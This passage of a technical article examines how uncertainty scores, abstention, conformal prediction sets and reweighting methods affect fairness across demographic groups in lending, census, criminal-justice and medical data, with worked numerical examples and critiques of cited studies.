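The left side is the uncertainty about the outcome. The right side is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is a mistake, plus an extra term for the chance of a mistake. With two classes, the extra term disappears because its weight, log₂(K − 1), is log₂ 1 = 0. The two uncertainties are then equal, because anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the outcome. With ten classes, as in the image datasets that Lahoti and colleagues also used, the weight would be about 3.2. The risk score uses a weight of 1 in both cases, so its formula is inspired by the inequality rather than derived from it.

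Lahoti and colleagues mention that a user could give the three parts different weights. Doubling the weight of the epistemic part would make the score reflect disagreement between members. In the earlier example, five members at 0.1 and five at 0.9 would score about 2.03 instead of 1.5, while ten members at 0.5 would still score 1.5. Better warnings for a missing group would still depend on the epistemic score identifying that group, which it didn't do for women.

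### Choosing which records to collect

Epistemic uncertainty might also help an organization decide whose records to collect. Lahoti and colleagues tested this with logistic regression and a separate pool of records with known outcomes. In each round, they added the records with the highest epistemic scores to the training data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy for the missing group. They compared this with choosing records at random, by the classifier's confidence or by Trust Score.

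On heart-disease data, a classifier trained on patients from Cleveland was about 60% accurate for patients from other countries. Adding 20% of the pool in order of epistemic score raised this to 90%, while the other methods stalled at around 70% even with 40% of the pool. For a classifier trained on white wine and applied to red, adding 10% of the pool raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

On the census and law-school data, the epistemic score again worked best for choosing records, but the gains were smaller because there was less accuracy to recover. By the earlier estimates, leaving these groups out lowers accuracy on them by only about half a percentage point. In the census data, the epistemic score for logistic regression also had an AUROC of 0.51 for identifying women, so it would hardly favor women's records over men's. A census agency that wanted more records of women would do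 better to select by sex.

The experiment also assumes that someone already knows the outcomes for the pool. A lender could use epistemic scores to choose which refused applicants get experimental loans, but it would have to make each loan before it could add the record.

### Average uncertainty as a measure of fairness

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, used uncertainty to compare whole groups. They call a model fair in this sense if its average uncertainty is the same for each group, and they treat a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 as unfair. Their classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each of its weights. Drawing ten sets of weights gives ten predictions for each person, p₁ to p₁₀. For one of the two outcomes, the uncertainties are

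epistemic = average of (pₘ − p̄)², and aleatoric = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ).

This epistemic measure is the variance of the predictions, whereas Risk Advisor uses a difference between entropies.

Kuzucu and colleagues found that larger groups had more epistemic uncertainty in COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records of criminal offenders that shows whether they reoffended. Epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects more than the number of records.

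| Group | Records | Share who reoffended | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 52% | 0.0006 |
| White | 2,103 | 39% | 0.0004 |
| Men | 4,997 | 48% | 0.0006 |
| Women | 1,175 | 35% | 0.0003 |

Men outnumbered women by more than four to one, but epistemic uncertainty was twice as high for men. People under 25 and people over 45 had about 1,300 records each, yet the uncertainty was more than four times as high for the younger group.

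Kuzucu and colleagues rightly conclude that the number of records can mislead. They attribute the higher uncertainty for Black people and men to imbalanced outcomes in those groups, but their own figures contradict this: outcomes are closer to an even split among Black people and men than among white people and women.

The even split may be the cause. Neural networks usually add up evidence as log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. The same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is near 50%. A change of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 10% by only 0.9. The variance is then nearly eight times as high at 50% as at 10%, even if the model has learned as much about one person as the other. A group with outcomes near an even split can therefore show more epistemic uncertainty even when it doesn't lack data.

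The results for Adult are hard to use. The table shows higher epistemic uncertainty for women than for men and for Black people than for white people, as expected given that the dataset has fewer records for women and Black people, but the text says that the bias is against men. The table also gives women an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01 but a total uncertainty of only 0.0008, which is impossible if the total is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The classifier was also poor. It was correct for 87% of women, when labelling them all low earners would have been correct for 89%. An aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01 would mean that the classifier was nearly certain about everybody, but it was wrong about 27% of men.

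Tests on artificial data show more about what the measure can miss. Kuzucu and colleagues built a dataset on which the classifier was 93% accurate for one group and 74% for the other, while both kinds of uncertainty differed by only about 5% between the groups. On another dataset, accuracy was 95% for both groups, but epistemic uncertainty was 2.75 times as high for one of them. They use these examples to prove that equal uncertainty doesn't imply equal error rates, or the reverse. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), which develops a fairness measure for language models, criticises the approach for not considering uncertainty and correctness together. A group that gets confident wrong answers can have the same low average uncertainty as one that gets confident right answers, even though it is worse off.

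### Hospital patients and newer models

Tests on hospital records had already suggested that uncertainty scores rarely pick out people by sex or ethnicity. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, leaving out one group of patients at a time. Ensembles, Bayesian networks and the other methods could not distinguish the missing group from other patients, whether it was defined by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. The exception was newborns, who differed from the training patients on a larger share of features than any other group. When one random feature was multiplied by up to 10,000, most models became more confident about the corrupted records.

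*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detection methods on newer hospital data. The best could tell patients in one database from patients in another almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When trained on white patients only, the same method reached just 0.61 at picking out patients of other ethnicities, and no other method did better. Ethnicity was harder to detect because patient records differ visibly between databases but mostly not between ethnic groups in the same hospitals.

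Since then, many analysts have started making predictions from tables with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance, usually on millions of artificial tables. A user supplies records with known outcomes together with the new cases, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on repayment of home-equity credit, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. Distribution shift lowered their AUC by 0.003 to 0.060. The largest losses came in the blood-lead data, where the records and the new cases came from households at different levels of poverty. The study measured only how well the models predicted, not whether users could have detected the problem from the models' uncertainty.

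Choosing which records such a model sees takes little compute because it needs no retraining. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests a method that selects them by uncertainty. After this selection, the models predicted people's group from their other features less accurately than after the alternative corrections, which the paper links to fairer predictions. On data about public health insurance and diabetes, where unfairness was already small, the corrections reduced accuracy without necessarily making the predictions fairer. The method can only choose among existing records, so it cannot add any for a group that has none.

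Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, repeated the census test using two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, with women as the new population. They judged batches of 128 people instead of individuals. Of 15 existing detection methods, 12 flagged practically every batch of women. The 12 included simple measures of the model's confidence, the kind of score that had failed to identify individual women.

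Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose a score ranks a random woman above a random man 57% of the time, as in Risk Advisor's best result. If the scores follow bell curves, the average score of 128 women will exceed that of 128 men about 98% of the time. An organization can therefore notice that its applicants have changed even if it can't tell which of them are unlike its training data. A batch with only a few women would be much harder to detect.

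But the alarms did not mean that the model was doing badly, since its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher for women. Nguyen and colleagues developed a method called CALD to raise an alarm only when accuracy falls. It briefly retrains the last layers of the network to contradict its own predictions for the new batch while staying correct on a reference set with known outcomes. If the new people resemble those in the reference set, contradicting the predictions also causes errors on the reference set. If they don't, the network can contradict the predictions and stay correct on the reference set, and its unusually low error there triggers the alarm.

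CALD raised no alarm on any batch of women. It was less reliable on other data. In a credit-default dataset, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which Nguyen and colleagues count as harmless. CALD raised no alarm on 76% of those batches with TabICL, but it raised one on every batch with TabPFN. On newer census income data, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points, it raised no alarm on 98% of batches with TabPFN and 42% with TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues chose how fast the network retrained using data from the shifted populations, which a real user wouldn't have, but a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

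Not flagging women is correct only if the right test is whether the model is less accurate for women than for men. That comparison measures the gap between the groups, not the accuracy lost by excluding women from the training data. A model that labelled everyone a low earner would pass this test, because it would be about 20 points more accurate for women.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove why no method that looks only at features can match its alarms perfectly to harm. The change in error between two populations is

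new error − old error = average over the old population of (r − 1) × e.

Here e is 1 for people the model gets wrong and 0 for everyone else, and r is how many times as common their combination of features and outcome is in the new population as in the original. In the degree example, the rule is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 men. If people like those 200 become half as common, error falls from 20% to 10%, no matter how the mix of the other 800 changes. A detector without outcomes can't distinguish the 200 from the rest, so it reacts to changes among all 1,000.

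The method excludes concept shift because Nguyen and colleagues consider it undetectable without outcomes from the new population. A few outcomes would sometimes be enough to detect it. In the concept-shift example, the male-trained model predicts about 15 high earners among 20 female graduates, but an analyst who obtained their actual incomes would find about 5.

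## What happens to each group when uncertain cases are refused or passed on

Uncertainty scores often fail to pick out members of a group missing from the training data, but organizations still use them to choose which cases a model should decide. A selective classifier abstains on some cases, meaning it makes no prediction and leaves them to a person or another procedure. Abstention usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but groups that the model already served well can get most of the improvement.

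### A lender that acts only on confident predictions

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it predicts, so a 20% chance of repayment is a prediction of default with a confidence of 0.8. The lender picks a threshold and lets the model decide only the cases where its confidence reaches that threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides. The accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on the decided cases against coverage as the threshold rises.

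Suppose 800 applicants have long credit files and 200 have thin ones, and that an auditor somehow knows who would repay.

| Model's confidence | Long files: applicants / correct | Thin files: applicants / correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 500 / 475 | 40 / 30 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 / 160 | 60 / 42 |
| Below 0.7 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 68 |

Three thresholds give three points on each group's curve.

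| Threshold | Long files: decided / accuracy | Thin files: decided / accuracy | Everyone: decided / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% / 87.5% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 84% |
| 0.7 | 87.5% / 90.7% | 50% / 72% | 80% / 88.4% |
| 0.9 | 62.5% / 95% | 20% / 75% | 54% / 93.5% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the lender defers 80% of applicants with thin files and 37.5% of those with long ones. Accuracy rises by 7.5 points for long files and by 5 for thin files, so the gap between them widens from 17.5 points to 20. Overall accuracy rises by 9.5 points, more than in either group. Part of this increase occurs because thin files, on which the model is less accurate, fall from 20% of the decided cases to 7%.

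### Why the worst-served group gains least

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five image and text datasets. The models predicted hair color in photos, whether a bird was a waterbird, whether a chest X-ray showed fluid around the lung, whether an online comment was toxic, and how two sentences related logically. Each dataset has a misleading clue. For example, doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. The researchers grouped the examples by each combination of answer and clue. One group was patients with fluid but no tube or other device. Doctors most need to find these patients because they may be untreated.

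Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models abstained more. In the sentence data, when the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In the X-ray, bird and comment data, the worst-served group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the hair-color photos, that group's accuracy fell steadily, so the model's most confident predictions about it were the most likely to be wrong.

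Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a reference that keeps the same number of correct and incorrect predictions but picks them at random, ignoring groups. In the lending example, the 0.9 threshold keeps 505 of the 840 correct predictions and 35 of the 160 wrong ones. Keeping the same proportions of correct and wrong predictions for thin files would make accuracy on those files about 87%, rather than 75%. The real models were much less accurate than this reference on their worst groups.

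The explanation lies in each group's margins. A prediction's margin is its confidence, rescaled so that a coin toss counts as zero, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. A threshold of τ removes everything between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group with margins below m, then

accuracy on decided cases = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

The table applies this to three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, using a threshold of 1.

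| Average margin | Accuracy, all cases | Share decided | Accuracy, decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves, and for a wider family of symmetric distributions, increasing the threshold always raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and always lowers it for one that starts below.

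A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall behind the random reference if it has too small a share of the cases with near-zero margins, which the model drops first. The group with an average margin of 0.25 has 2.5 times the error rate of the group with an average of 1, but only 1.6 times as many margins near zero, so abstention removes too few of its mistakes. Deferring both groups equally often would leave it even further behind. A lender may therefore have to choose between similar deferral rates and similar accuracy.

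The researchers then retrained the models to reduce error on whichever group they classified least accurately. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any abstention. As the new models abstained more, accuracy for the worst group consistently rose at about the same rate as the random reference, though it fell slightly short of that reference for the birds and X-rays. The method needs group labels during training and can't help a group with no records.

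These datasets contain misleading clues by design, so they don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found little imbalance by gender in models that predict students' answers to math questions. When the models decided 80% of cases, they abstained on 19–22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. They abstained more often for older students (22–29%) than for the youngest (15–18%), probably because the older students' questions were harder. Similar abstention rates don't show that accuracy improved equally across groups.

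### Mistakes that a threshold cannot catch

Deferring uncertain cases catches only the mistakes made with high uncertainty. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) sorts training records by how a model's predictions change during training. For each record, it saves the model's probability p for the true outcome at several stages, then averages p and p(1 − p). The second average measures aleatoric uncertainty. Records with low uncertainty are "Easy" if their average p is high and "Hard" if it is low. The rest are "Ambiguous".

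If one patient's p is 0.9 throughout and another's is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.09 for both. The model is confidently right about the first patient and confidently wrong about the second, and a rule that defers uncertain cases does not defer either. As an example of the second kind, Seedat and colleagues describe patients who survive although their records closely resemble those of patients who die.

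New patients' outcomes aren't known yet, so their cases are sorted by comparing their features with those of the training records. This can identify Ambiguous cases but can't reliably separate Hard from Easy ones, because Hard and Easy cases have similar features. Concept shift in a group missing from the training data can cause the same problem.

### Abstaining only when the data rule out both answers

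O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, object that models with confidence thresholds abstain most on small groups, because a few records don't justify much confidence. They reduced each feature in the Adult census data to two or three categories and put people with identical records into cells. Cells of 25 people or fewer held 37% of non-white people and 9% of white people. The objection holds for models whose confidence reflects the number of records, but in many models it doesn't. Kuzucu and colleagues found more epistemic uncertainty in some larger groups.

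Their alternative starts from the rule that people with identical records must get the same prediction. If T of the N people in a cell have the outcome, and every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the cell's true rate follows a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution. From this they calculate how many people, K, would have the outcome in another sample of N. The model can predict only "nobody" or "everybody", so the test is:

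- rule out "nobody" if P(K = 0) is below α/2;
- rule out "everybody" if P(K = N) is below α/2;
- abstain if both are ruled out.

(The published formula for the upper limit would rule out "everybody" in every cell, because a cumulative probability always reaches 1 at K = N. The version above fits the paper's own examples.)

When α is 0.00001, the test rules out neither answer for a cell where three of six people have the outcome, because another six people would have a 4.9% chance of including nobody with the outcome and the same chance of including only people with it. If 51 of 100 people have the outcome, both chances are below one in a billion billion, so the test rules out both answers and the model abstains. For the cell of six, the model picks the answer that best fits broader groups, such as everyone of the same sex and occupation. The method chooses predictions for all cells together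 so that the totals in every such group are plausible, and uses the largest α for which this is possible.

In COMPAS, a set of criminal records, 126 men share the same age band, charge and number of earlier offenses. Of these men, 45% reoffended, but a decision tree, a neural network and a model adjusted for fairness all predicted that none would. The new method abstains on all 126.

| Data | Share left undecided | New method's accuracy on the rest | Best of three other models on the same people |
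|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| COMPAS | 9.6% | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Bank marketing | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

O'Neill and Costello attribute the many abstentions on Adult to features that are too weak for reliable predictions. The test itself also causes abstentions, because it checks whether everyone in a cell could plausibly have the same outcome, not whether one answer is usually right. In the degree example from the first section, the test would rule out both answers for male graduates and for other men, so it would abstain on all 1,000 men, although the simple rule predicts 80% of them correctly.

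Large cells are the most likely to fail the test. The undecided people in Adult belong to 63 cells, which average 362 people each. Cells of 100 or more contain 75% of white people but 25% of non-white people, so the method may well defer white people more often. It avoids penalizing small groups for their size by making predictions for them even though those predictions are the least certain.

The accuracy figures are also hard to trust because the method used the outcomes of the same people it was tested on. COMPAS has fewer than four people per cell on average, so a method that uses each cell's outcomes can match many of them without predicting anything. The other models had used 80% of the outcomes, but their settings were chosen to limit such memorization. A test on new people is needed to show whether the nine-point lead is real.

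### Giving several answers instead of none

A model can also show uncertainty by listing every answer it rates as plausible. Conformal prediction builds these lists, called prediction sets, and guarantees that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the true answer. This share is called coverage, a term also used for the share of cases a model decides.

The method holds back n records with known outcomes and scores each by how badly the true outcome fits the model's prediction. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the best fit. A new person's set contains every outcome that scores no worse than the cutoff. The guarantee holds only if new people come from the same population as the held-back records. It is also an average over everyone, so the sets may contain the true outcome for 95% of one group and 75% of another.

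Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equalized coverage as a fairness standard. For each group a,

P(true outcome is in the set | group = a) ≥ 1 − α.

They calculate a separate cutoff for each group from its own held-back records. Their version produces ranges for numerical outcomes, such as a student's college grades. If the model has learned little about a group, the ranges become wide, a sign that the user should collect more data. But if a group has only eight held-back records, the 90% cutoff would be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so everyone in the group gets every possible answer. This meets the guarantee but gives the user no information. A group with no records can't have a cutoff of its own.

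For a loan, a prediction set containing both "repay" and "default" amounts to abstention. The model in the lending example correctly classifies 70% of thin files and 87.5% of long ones. If every set includes the model's top prediction, reaching 90% coverage in each group requires giving both answers for at least 20% of applicants with thin files and at least 2.5% of those with long files.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether prediction sets help all groups equally. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks, and gave each person 50 cases. Some participants had no help. Others saw sets made with one cutoff for everybody, with separate cutoffs for each group, or by a method that fixes the average number of answers. The table compares the two kinds of cutoff. The ratio divides the improvement in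 the odds of a right answer for the most-helped group by that for the least-helped group, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | Gap in average set size: one cutoff / separate | Ratio of benefits: one cutoff / separate |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photo, by age | 0.75 / 3.16 answers | 1.26 / 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 0.03 / 0.43 | 1.12 / 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording, by gender | 0.07 / 0.71 | 1.01 / 1.28 |

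Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. The sets must include more answers to cover a group that is hard for the model to classify, and longer sets are less useful. With separate cutoffs, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photos of younger people and fell by 9% for photos of older people, though the fall could be due to chance.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead, but one of their own results shows that equal sizes don't guarantee equal benefit. With the method that fixes the average number of answers, set sizes for men's and women's biographies differed by only 0.01, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34.

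Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the comparison with language models in place of people and added a fourth task, predicting income brackets from the ACSIncome census data. Across five ways of making the sets, smaller gaps in coverage between groups went with less equal benefits in all four tasks, while smaller gaps in set size went with more equal benefits. In the census task, using a separate cutoff for each race increased the average set from 5.35 brackets to 7.16 without raising overall coverage. The same method was less fair whether people or language models did the tasks, but the size of the disparity differed. For the recordings, separate cutoffs gave one group 28% more benefit than the other when people did the task and 79% more when a language model did.

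Equal coverage for two groups can also hide differences within them. If three quarters of women work in jobs where their prediction sets have 95% coverage and the rest work in jobs where coverage is 75%, women's average coverage is 90%, the same as for men who have 90% in every job. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a correction that, within each occupation, raises scores for the sex with higher coverage and lowers them for the other, while keeping each sex's overall coverage guarantee. The paper also proves a limit on how far any method can shrink the gaps within occupations while keeping overall coverage equal.

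### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

When a case goes to a loan officer, the lender can hide the model's prediction or show it with a warning. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues call these selective abstention and selective friction in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026). They compare the two in hypothetical cases about consumer credit and reoffending, without an experiment on people. Both apply when the prediction's entropy exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold when there are two outcomes.

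They argue that under the UK's Equality Act 2010, uncertainty is too loosely tied to race or sex for either approach to count as direct discrimination, but that withholding could be indirect discrimination. The threshold applies to everyone, but if it sends more members of a protected group to manual review, its members wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual officers. The lender would then have to show that withholding is a proportionate way to reduce mistakes and that a less harmful alternative would not work.

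Sargeant and colleagues list recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group and adding a warning as alternatives. Group thresholds look risky because treating people differently by race could be direct discrimination, which the Act almost never lets a lender justify. A warning keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the information in the prediction. In the lending example, 69% of the predictions the model would withhold for thin files are correct.

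They conclude that warnings are legally preferable but leave open whether the warnings improve decisions. A loan officer may follow the prediction anyway, or may see the warning and refuse a loan that the model alone would have approved. If officers refuse such loans more often for one group, the warning harms the people it should protect. Since 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court has similarly required that COMPAS risk scores shown to judges at sentencing carry written warnings about the tool's limits. Critics doubt that judges can set aside a number they have already seen.

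### What the human reviewer has to add

Accuracy on the decided cases doesn't show whether abstention helped a group, because its other members still get decisions from someone. If the model decides a share c of a group with accuracy a, and reviewers decide the rest with accuracy h, then

group's accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Passing on uncertain cases improves accuracy only if the reviewers' accuracy on those cases, h, is higher than the model's. In the lending example, with a threshold of 0.9, the model is right on 75% of the long files it passes on and 69% of the thin ones. Suppose loan officers are right about 80% of the long files they review but only 65% of the thin ones. Review would then raise accuracy on long files and lower it on thin ones.

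| | Model decides everything | Model and officers | Model's accuracy on the cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long files | 87.5% | 89.4% | 95% |
| Thin files | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone | 84% | 84.9% | 93.5% |

The model's record on thin files improves by 5 points, while applicants with thin files get worse decisions than before.

There is little good evidence on how well people decide the cases passed to them. Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, but mistakenly describe the judges as lenders. In that study, most judges who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance, though a small minority beat the algorithm.

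Reviewers can't predict the outcome of a case like the 126 identical COMPAS records more accurately than the model if they have only the same record. They need more information, such as an interview or, for a thin credit file, bank statements. If the model is uncertain because it was trained on few records from a group, a reviewer who has rarely dealt with that group may be no more accurate.

Reviewers also need time. The 0.9 threshold sends 460 of the 1,000 applications to officers, and 35% of those have thin files. If officers clear the backlog by refusing whatever they can't check, applicants are refused because the model abstained. An institution could even defer people it would rather not serve and present this as caution by citing the model's uncertainty, a risk that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls strategic abstention.

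UK data protection law may encourage reviews that add nothing. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement", so a firm might avoid them by adding a reviewer who approves every model decision. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. A lender that withholds predictions from its officers can still keep them on file and compare the predictions and the officers' decisions with actual outcomes, separately for each group. But because of the selective labels problem, that comparison would cover only the applicants the officers approved.

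## Reweighting the training data to protect the worst-off group

Passing uncertain cases to a loan officer leaves the model unchanged. A lender can instead retrain the model to make fewer mistakes on the group where it is least accurate. This usually means giving some training records more weight, either because their group is rare or because the model misclassifies them.

### What a large weight costs

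Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a number that measures how far predictions are from the true outcomes. Importance weighting minimizes a weighted sum instead:

Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ, where wᵢ = (desired share of person i's group) / (its share of the training data).

Suppose a file has 990 records of group A and 10 of group B, and the lender wants the groups to count equally. Each A record gets a weight of 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 and each B record a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. Ten people now supply half of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on who those ten happen to be. The effective sample size measures this:

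(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (990 × 0.505² + 10 × 50²) ≈ 40.

The weighted average is about as uncertain as a plain average of 40 records, although the file has 1,000. If the file has no records of B, the formula divides by zero.

A smaller weight is often better. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive a limit on the extra loss in the population where the model will be used. The two also proposed the correction for changed base rates in the census section. If λ is the share of the total weight that goes to group B, the limit is

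a × (λ − B's share of that population)² + c × (λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A).

The first term is the error from training for the wrong population, and the constant a is larger when the groups need different models. The second term is the error from noise, and the expression in brackets equals one divided by the effective sample size.

| B's share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1% (no weighting) | 1,000 |
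| 10% | 550 |
| 25% | 147 |
| 50% | 40 |

The best λ lies between B's share of the training data and its share of the target population, and it moves toward the target share as the number of training records grows. Asiaee and Aryan tested this on artificial data in which the minority made up 10% of the training records and 50% of the target population. Loss was lowest at a λ of about 30%, and weighting the minority all the way to 50% did slightly worse than not reweighting at all.

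They also trained on 500 Adult records, only five of them from women, and tested on a population that was half women. Accuracy was 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.3% with the compromise. The compromise avoided the loss of accuracy from full weights but barely improved on using no weights. That fits the earlier finding that men's records predict women's incomes nearly as well as women's own records do.

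### Training for the worst group

Importance weights depend on a group's size, but a small group may be easy to predict and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights by loss. It looks for the model whose highest average loss in any group is as low as possible:

minimize, over models, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient algorithm for this. Each group starts with the same weight. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and η is 1, their weights go from 0.50 each to 0.40 and 0.60. The second group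 keeps gaining weight as long as its loss is higher.

The table compares the three approaches' accuracy for the worst group on image and text datasets with misleading clues, like those in the abstention experiments.

| Task | Ordinary training | Weighting groups equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

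Weighting the groups equally produced most of the improvement on the photos but failed on the sentences, where the model seems to have focused on the rare group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO also requires keeping the network from memorizing its training data. A network that has memorized everything has almost no loss in any group, so changing the groups' weights makes no difference. With standard settings, networks trained with ordinary training and group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group in the hair-color photos correctly. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, accuracy on the worst group was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training.

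The worst-off group isn't always the under-represented one. In the census data, models make more mistakes about men, even when women are rare in the training data. Group DRO with sex as the group would therefore probably give men the extra weight, but that can't remove the noise that makes their incomes harder to predict.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, partly because of legal limits on collecting it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a version of robust training that needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. It minimizes

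C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η.

People with a loss below η contribute nothing, and squaring the excess above η gives the largest losses the most influence. With η at 0.5, losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population and C is set to √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), the result is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so reducing it protects all of them. C is 5.7 when the smallest group is 20% of the population and about 140 when it is 1%, so the guarantee becomes very loose for small groups. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no algorithm can protect a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

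The method is designed for online services, where people who get poor predictions leave and stop providing data. In a simulation based on ratings from 1,000 people, it raised median satisfaction with a text autocomplete system from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 for tweets in African-American English.

They also warned that the method is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that need protection. In the degree example, the 100 male graduates who earn less than $50,000 have high losses because the model correctly gives male graduates a 75% chance of earning more. Giving those 100 more weight in training would make that estimate worse.

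### Adversarially reweighted learning

In 2020, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues tried to direct the weight toward groups instead of scattered exceptions. Their method trains two models in turn. The learner predicts the outcome. The adversary receives each person's features and true outcome, but not their race or sex, and chooses weights that make the learner's total loss as high as possible. The learner then adjusts to reduce it:

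minimize over the learner, maximize over the adversary: Σ λᵢ × lossᵢ,

with λᵢ = 1 + n × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ).

Here n is the number of people and fᵢ is the adversary's output for person i, between 0 and 1. If the outputs for four people are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 in the formula keeps everyone in the training data. Because the weights always average 2, the adversary distributes only half of the total weight.

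A linear model worked best as the adversary. It can raise the weight of a broad region, such as high earners with little schooling, but it can't pick out individual records whose outcomes are wrong or unusual.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues removed race and sex from the data and used them only to compute AUC for white people, Black people, men, women and the four combinations. Each cell below gives the lowest AUC of any group, then the AUC of the smallest group.

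| Training method | Adult | Law school |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.867 / 0.875 | 0.790 / 0.824 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' method | 0.843 / 0.891 | 0.638 / 0.677 |
| The same, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 / 0.933 | 0.683 / 0.729 |
| Importance weights by group | 0.876 / 0.883 | 0.772 / 0.775 |
| Importance weights by group and outcome | 0.877 / 0.932 | 0.784 / 0.785 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.881 / 0.942 | 0.798 / 0.832 |

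Adversarial reweighting did best in every column and raised overall AUC by about one point on both datasets. The earlier method did badly on the law-school data, perhaps unsurprisingly, since its designers had warned about admissions. Importance weighting by group lowered AUC from 0.824 to 0.775 for the group whose weight it increased most, which is the danger of a small effective sample.

The gains in the lowest AUC are small, at 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on the law-school data. The repeated runs differed only in the networks' starting values, so they don't show how much the results depend on who was in the test set. On COMPAS, the lowest AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues also tested a method that narrows gaps in false positive rates. It reached 0.805 on the law-school data, better than their own method.

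After reweighting, the group with the lowest AUC was white in both datasets. On Adult, it was white men, whose AUC rose only from 0.879 to 0.881, while Black women gained the most, from 0.875 to 0.942. On the law-school data, white women had the lowest AUC both before and after. Black students already had a higher AUC than white students, 0.828 against 0.799, but AUC doesn't measure the overprediction for Black students.

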